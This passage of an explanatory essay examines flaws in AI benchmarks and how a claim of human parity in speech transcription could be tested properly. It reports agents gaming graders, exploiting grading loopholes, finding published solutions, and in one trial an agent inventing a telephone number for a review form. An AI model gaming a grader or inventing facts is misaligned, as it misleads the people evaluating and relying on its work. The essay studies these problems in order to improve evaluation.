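| EdgeBench, grading | the grading procedure had a loophole | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | the feedback gave away too much | 0.835 |
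| Finding causes in data | the task generator followed a predictable pattern | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | agents could find the published solutions | 0.447 |

Shao and colleagues say these individual cases should not be read as averages for whole benchmarks. A gap of 1.00 on 3 per cent of the tasks would add only 3 points to an average score. EdgeBench's developers found their two cases while building the benchmark, and the researchers constructed the fourth case as a probe. The Frontier Science figure is also uncertain. It is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the published source (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403), and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

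### Always answering "unsafe"

A summary score can mislead even when the grader marks every item correctly. R-Judge is a safety benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of what agents did and decides whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

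F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a share p of the records are unsafe, and a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share p of its verdicts are right, so its precision is p. Therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, which gives

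F1 = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this empty strategy beats five of the 21 models they tested, whose scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.57, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The strategy scores higher when more of the records are unsafe, and it would score 0.947 if 90 per cent were.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe records that a model gets right, does not have this flaw. In the table, the approximate figures follow from those that Wang and colleagues report:

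| | Unsafe records right | Safe records right | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100% | 4% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 0.702 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, almost always answers "unsafe". Its F1 score is still nearly the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini, which is much better at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

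The same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, looks safest on another benchmark, AgentHarm, for a different reason. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and Wang and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get a safety score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89, the highest of 18 models. But the score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. All the models in this audit date from 2024 and 2025, but the flaw in F1 doesn't depend on the model and would affect new ones too.

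### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score even if no test items leak. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, examined seven open models that developers had trained further on records of agents fixing software problems. SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, tests the same skill, and the models' scores on it had risen by 13 to 33 points. The researchers gave the models three other kinds of task from Django, the software project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench's most widely used version. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained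 programming problems. These are the results for one of the models:

| Task | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 7.0% | 40.2% |
| Write a function from its description | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Complete a half-written function | 60.2% | 55.2% |
| Repair a broken function | 47.4% | 40.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.2% |

Across the seven models and four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. The exception was writing functions from descriptions, where six of the seven models improved, though by less than 5 points. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training taught a narrow skill. The SWE-bench gains do measure improvement at fixing software problems with an agent's tools, and they overstate progress only if someone reads them as a measure of programming in general.

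The models were small, with at most about 32 billion parameters, and they worked on the Django tasks without the tools they were trained with. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading general-purpose models have improved on many kinds of coding task.

### Medical images that the model never sees

Models can still answer many visual benchmark questions without seeing the images, a weakness that partial-input baselines exposed in the first visual question-answering dataset. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on the questions from six visual benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, without supplying the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described the missing image in detail, as though they had seen it.

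The percentage makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose that a model scores 45 per cent on four-option questions when it can see the images, and guesses at random when it can't. It will score 25 per cent without them, and so keep

25 / 45 ≈ 56 per cent

of its accuracy while knowing nothing about the answers.

Another of their experiments avoids this objection. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result also does not measure the radiologists' skill at reading them, because the radiologists, unlike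 the model, had not studied thousands of the benchmark's questions.

Replacing the image gives a better idea of what a model uses. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3 per cent overall, higher than two of the systems that received the X-rays. The best system still showed some real skill, beating the text-only model by 10.4 per cent in balanced accuracy on questions that required the image.

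Benchmarks can still overstate what the newest models can do. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models on specialist examinations for doctors and dentists. Only GPT-5.6 beat an approximate human score. Yet the models scored above chance even when they saw only the answer options, without the question or the image.

### Scores that are too low

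Faults in a benchmark can also cause it to understate what models can do. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that language models tend to do better on contaminated multiple-choice questions but worse on questions with two or more writing errors.

SWE-Bench Pro had many more faults that could lower a score than raise one. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults, and Dan and colleagues ended up repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Sorting their categories by effect gives:

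| Effect | Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Can fail a correct solution | the tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 |
| | the instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
| | the grading program or its setup is faulty | 247 |
| Makes passing too easy | the instructions give away part of the solution | 22 |
| | the tests leave part of the work unchecked | 34 |
| Other | | 21 |

In one task, the instructions implied that a program should report the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Two agents followed the instructions and failed. Many of the changes to the grading setup applied to whole groups of tasks, so not every repair involved a wrongly rejected solution.

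On the 642 tasks in the new version, with outside access blocked, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 per cent and the weakest of eleven systems scored 87.2 per cent. Looking up answers during the test can't explain these scores, though the models may remember some of the public solutions from training. The repairs may also have favoured Opus 5 slightly, because one audit looked for faulty tasks among those that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed.

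Limits on computation can make scores too low as well. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The table shows the average improvement:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
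| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

Newer models generally reached higher scores with the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly underestimate them. However, the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The models could submit many answers, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Someone who doesn't know the right answer would have to pick one of the model's attempts, so they might not get the full benefit.

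An agent can also fail a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website that blocks automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend a few long, realistic tasks in which people may help with such obstacles. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's review form, which a test of the finished app would have missed. A single success shows that an agent can do the task, but not how reliably it can do so.

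### Freelance projects and mathematical proofs

Some of the clearest evidence of progress comes from work with no answer key to leak. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about 16 times as high. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

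Developers may have trained their models on similar projects, but an agent that learned to produce professional-quality work that way has the ability the index is meant to measure. The score could also still rise a lot, since the best agent's work fell short in nearly 59 per cent of the projects.

Proofs of open mathematical problems are even harder to explain away. There was no known solution for a model to memorise or look up, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, and the proof was in Lean a day later. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in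 my kitchen*.

These successes show what the models can do, but not how often they succeed. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had published solutions or progress on 372 problems in early October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000, so the rate was about 9 per cent, which is remarkable for unsolved research problems.

### Shortcut or gaming the grader?

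Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 definition of "shortcut" still fits the text-only X-ray model. The model learned to use clues in the wording of the training questions, and it could not look up answers or interfere with the grading.

"Gaming the grader" is a better description when an agent finds a way around the task during the test. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if there is direct evidence that the agent bypassed or misrepresented the task in a specific way, did so knowingly, and affected the grade or intended to. When a grader accepts an empty submission, the score is unearned, but the agent hasn't necessarily gamed the grader. When a model recites an answer from its training data, the problem is contamination.

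Whether the agent chose knowingly is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence has to come from its recorded actions and written reasoning. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently stricter than the other.

Some behaviour is both a learned shortcut and a way of gaming the grader. If developers train an agent by rewarding it for passing a weak grader, the agent may learn a general habit of exploiting such graders and then use it in a test.

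New data from another source will often expose a shortcut, but an agent that games the grader may do so on the new tasks too, so evaluators also have to examine how it passed. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information accessible by another. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and judged those passes by the same standard.

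## How should a claim of human parity be tested?

A test of human parity should start with a precise claim. "As accurate as people on telephone calls" could refer to ordinary or careful transcribers, and to calls between strangers or between relatives. Microsoft's system matched only some of these baselines.

The test must also measure the ability named in the claim. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the conclusion people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4 per cent included a human baseline, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

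One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It tests reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that lacks any one of the three could fail. Similarly, a word error rate on whole calls depends on detecting speech, telling speakers apart and following spelling conventions, as well as recognising words.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

Which people a system should be compared with depends on the claim. For general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. That sample would be a poor baseline for transcription, because most adults have never learned to transcribe.

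Experts who prepare for the task set a higher standard. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt raises the human score, as IBM's choice of its best transcriber did.

Crowd workers cost much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people for an average of 53 minutes at £15 an hour, which comes to

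424 × (53.48 / 60) × £15 ≈ £5,700

before any fees. These workers could use the internet and AI tools, so their scores don't show what people can do unaided.

Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying people properly, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and the test conditions.

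People and machines should also get the same instructions, context and tools. Microsoft's transcribers and the judges of its Chinese–English translations both lacked context. Supplying whole calls or articles avoids this problem, but the work takes longer.

### New material and a checked answer key

The test should use material from sources the model didn't train on. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering model that scored 76 per cent on material from one benchmark that it had seen in training, but below 2 per cent when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

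The speakers or authors should be new too. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) keeps each speaker's recordings in a single part of the data, so a model can't gain by memorising a voice. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial recogniser with secret training data. They have to pay for recordings of new people, and even then they can't be certain that the developer has no other recordings of those people.

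A faulty answer key can penalise careful people. In one item that Declerck and colleagues found, the passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. Checking a benchmark for faults is slow. Engineers spent 404 hours on the review of SWE-Bench Pro.

Researchers should use several datasets and report each one separately, because an average can hide a failure. *MS-Bench* (2026) does this for different recording conditions in multi-speaker speech. Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that more items from one benchmark can't show how a system would do on another. The drawback of separate reporting is that each condition needs enough speakers of its own.

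A parity test should also separately count serious errors, such as wrong names, reversed instructions and invented sentences. People have to judge which errors are serious, preferably without knowing which transcripts came from the machine. Serious errors may be rare. If they occur once in every thousand words, a test the size of the Switchboard half would have about 21, and chance alone could easily move that number to 12 or 30.

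### Uncertainty across speakers

Errors cluster by speaker, so a thousand words from one person are weaker evidence than a hundred words from each of ten people. Researchers commonly estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test results and measures how much the score varies. Many draw individual utterances, as though they were independent.

In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated groups of 30 strongly related utterances. The usual 95 per cent intervals, found by resampling single utterances, contained the true difference between two recognisers only 41.2 per cent of the time. Resampling whole groups raised this to 95.9 per cent. On real conversations and meetings, resampling whole groups made the intervals about 1.5 and 2 times as wide, respectively, but the better recogniser's lead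 remained clear in both.

This is still a problem in recent work. Mansoor and colleagues state that their intervals cover variation across messages but not across speakers. *Neyshekar* also gives intervals based on its 30 test contributors, and these are wider.

The result can also depend on how much weight each speaker gets. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compared two ways of adapting a recogniser to six people with impaired speech. One method was significantly better when the researchers pooled all the text, but not when each speaker counted equally. The other method worked better for only one speaker, who had contributed little text.

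### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if people and the machine were equally accurate. Unsurprising results may mean that they are equally accurate, or that the test was too small to reveal a difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that such a test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, never for it. Microsoft's non-significant results therefore didn't establish parity. If non-significant results were enough, researchers could make parity easier to claim by testing fewer speakers.

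Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test presumes a meaningful difference until the data rule it out. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, as Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. One is meant to rule out that the machine is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by that much. With the usual 5 per cent error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

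Stolcke and Droppo's figures for individual speakers allow a rough version of this test on Microsoft's results, with negative numbers favouring the machine:

| | Machine minus transcribers | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 40 speakers | −0.1 points | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| CallHome, 38 speakers | −0.9 points | −2.1 to +0.3 |

The Switchboard result passes with a margin of one point but fails with a margin of half a point. The CallHome result fails with either margin. But parity usually means that a machine equals or beats people, and only the first of the two tests matters for that claim. The CallHome result passes the first test with a one-point margin, because the interval excludes the machine being a full point worse.

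This analysis is more favourable to Microsoft than its non-significant tests alone, but it has weaknesses. It sets the margin after the results were known, and the CallHome figures leave out two people who shared a telephone and whose speech the machine transcribed very badly. The human baseline still comes from Microsoft's vendor rather than IBM's more careful transcribers.

### How many speakers?

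Suppose that word error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of three points, and that researchers want to detect a true difference of one point. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of success. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If people and the machine transcribe different speakers, each group needs

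n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 142 speakers

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

It is much cheaper to have both transcribe the same speakers, because people who are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. With the correlation of 0.65 that Stolcke and Droppo found on Switchboard, the variance of the difference is

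3² + 3² − 2 × 0.65 × 3 × 3 = 6.3

and the number of speakers falls to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6.3 / 1² ≈ 50

To show equivalence, the values become 1.645 and 1.28, assuming that the true difference is zero:

| Aim | Different speakers (per group) | Same speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a one-point difference | 142 | 50 |
| Show equivalence within one point | 155 | 54 |
| Show equivalence within half a point | 617 | 216 |

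Halving the margin quadruples the number of speakers needed. Herron and colleagues explain that recording more speech from each person helps much less, because people would still differ from one another. The Switchboard speakers averaged about 535 words each. At an error rate of 6 per cent, chance errors in a sample that size account for roughly one point of the three-point spread. Even unlimited speech from each person would only reduce the number of speakers needed from 142 to about 125.

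### A design for telephone calls

A new test of Microsoft's original claim could work as follows:

1. **Conditions.** Test calls between strangers and calls between relatives, and report them separately. Noisy calls or other accents would each need their own sample.
2. **Recordings.** Record new people after the recogniser's training has ended, and score one speaker per call so that the results are independent.
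3. **Transcribers.** Recruit an ordinary commercial service and a group of trained professionals who listen several times and have a colleague check their work. Divide the calls at random among at least a dozen people in each grade and report the average, not the best.
4. **Context.** Give people and the machine the same whole calls and the same spelling guide.
5. **Reference.** Have a separate team prepare the reference transcripts without seeing anyone else's. Publish the scoring rules before the test.
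6. **Decision.** Set a margin of one point in advance, and compare the machine with each grade of transcriber in each condition.

For calls between strangers, 54 speakers would be enough only if the machine were exactly as accurate as the transcribers. If it were 0.3 points worse, the test would need 80. Calls between relatives need more speakers because results vary more. On CallHome, the difference between the machine and the transcribers had a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so the test would need about 154 speakers even if the two were equally accurate. It is therefore reasonable to plan for 80 speakers for calls between strangers and 160 for calls between relatives. For a new condition, Knopov and Shvai's results support running a pilot and planning for a standard deviation near the upper end of the pilot's estimate.

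The margin is the most debatable part. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) based their margin on how much human annotators vary. By that standard, a language model could stand in for a person in rating films but not in judging political statements. IBM's three checked transcribers differed by up to 0.5 points on Switchboard and 1.0 on CallHome, so a one-point margin is generous for Switchboard's calls between strangers.

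Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin set it at the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for parity claims, because the smallest studies would get the widest margins.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to such a test is the amount of work it requires. At three minutes of speech per person, as on Switchboard, 240 speakers would supply 12 hours of speech. At the working speeds reported earlier, the ordinary transcripts would take about 60 hours, the careful ones up to 190, and the reference transcript 480 to 600. The total is roughly 730 to 850 hours, not counting the work of recruiting speakers. Although that is a lot for a routine comparison of two models, it is modest for a claim that a company intends to announce publicly.

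In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest that models that imitate people could make early tests cheaper. They warn that these models probably underrepresent human fatigue, biases and diversity, and they would still use real people for the final evaluation. Such models would be no use for testing a parity claim, because the test must itself measure how accurate people are.

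Private tests also age quickly. Kapoor and colleagues list five popular AI benchmarks that gained successors within two years. Developers can learn from repeated scores even if they never see the questions, so a private test is most reliable the first time they use it. One use is enough to test a parity claim, but the result applies only to the version tested. The next version needs new recordings and new human transcripts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends disclosing a test's procedures, its age and its evaluators' credentials, but not necessarily the live questions. Outsiders could then judge the method without spoiling the test.

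Kulveit and colleagues mainly object that comparing machines with people encourages developers to replace workers. They think it would be better to measure how well people and AI perform together. They cite a finding that the most accurate AI does not always give the best joint results, because people can struggle to predict when it will be wrong. A company buying a recogniser might care less about parity than about how long its staff take to correct the transcripts and how many serious errors they miss.

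This is a good reason to run a second test, but not to accept a weaker test of parity. Kulveit and colleagues themselves would keep tests of AI working alone as a cheap first stage. Tests on real tasks also have limits. Kapoor and colleagues' trial with the iPhone app cost about $1,000, and they acknowledge that with so few runs, chance variation can exceed the differences between agents.
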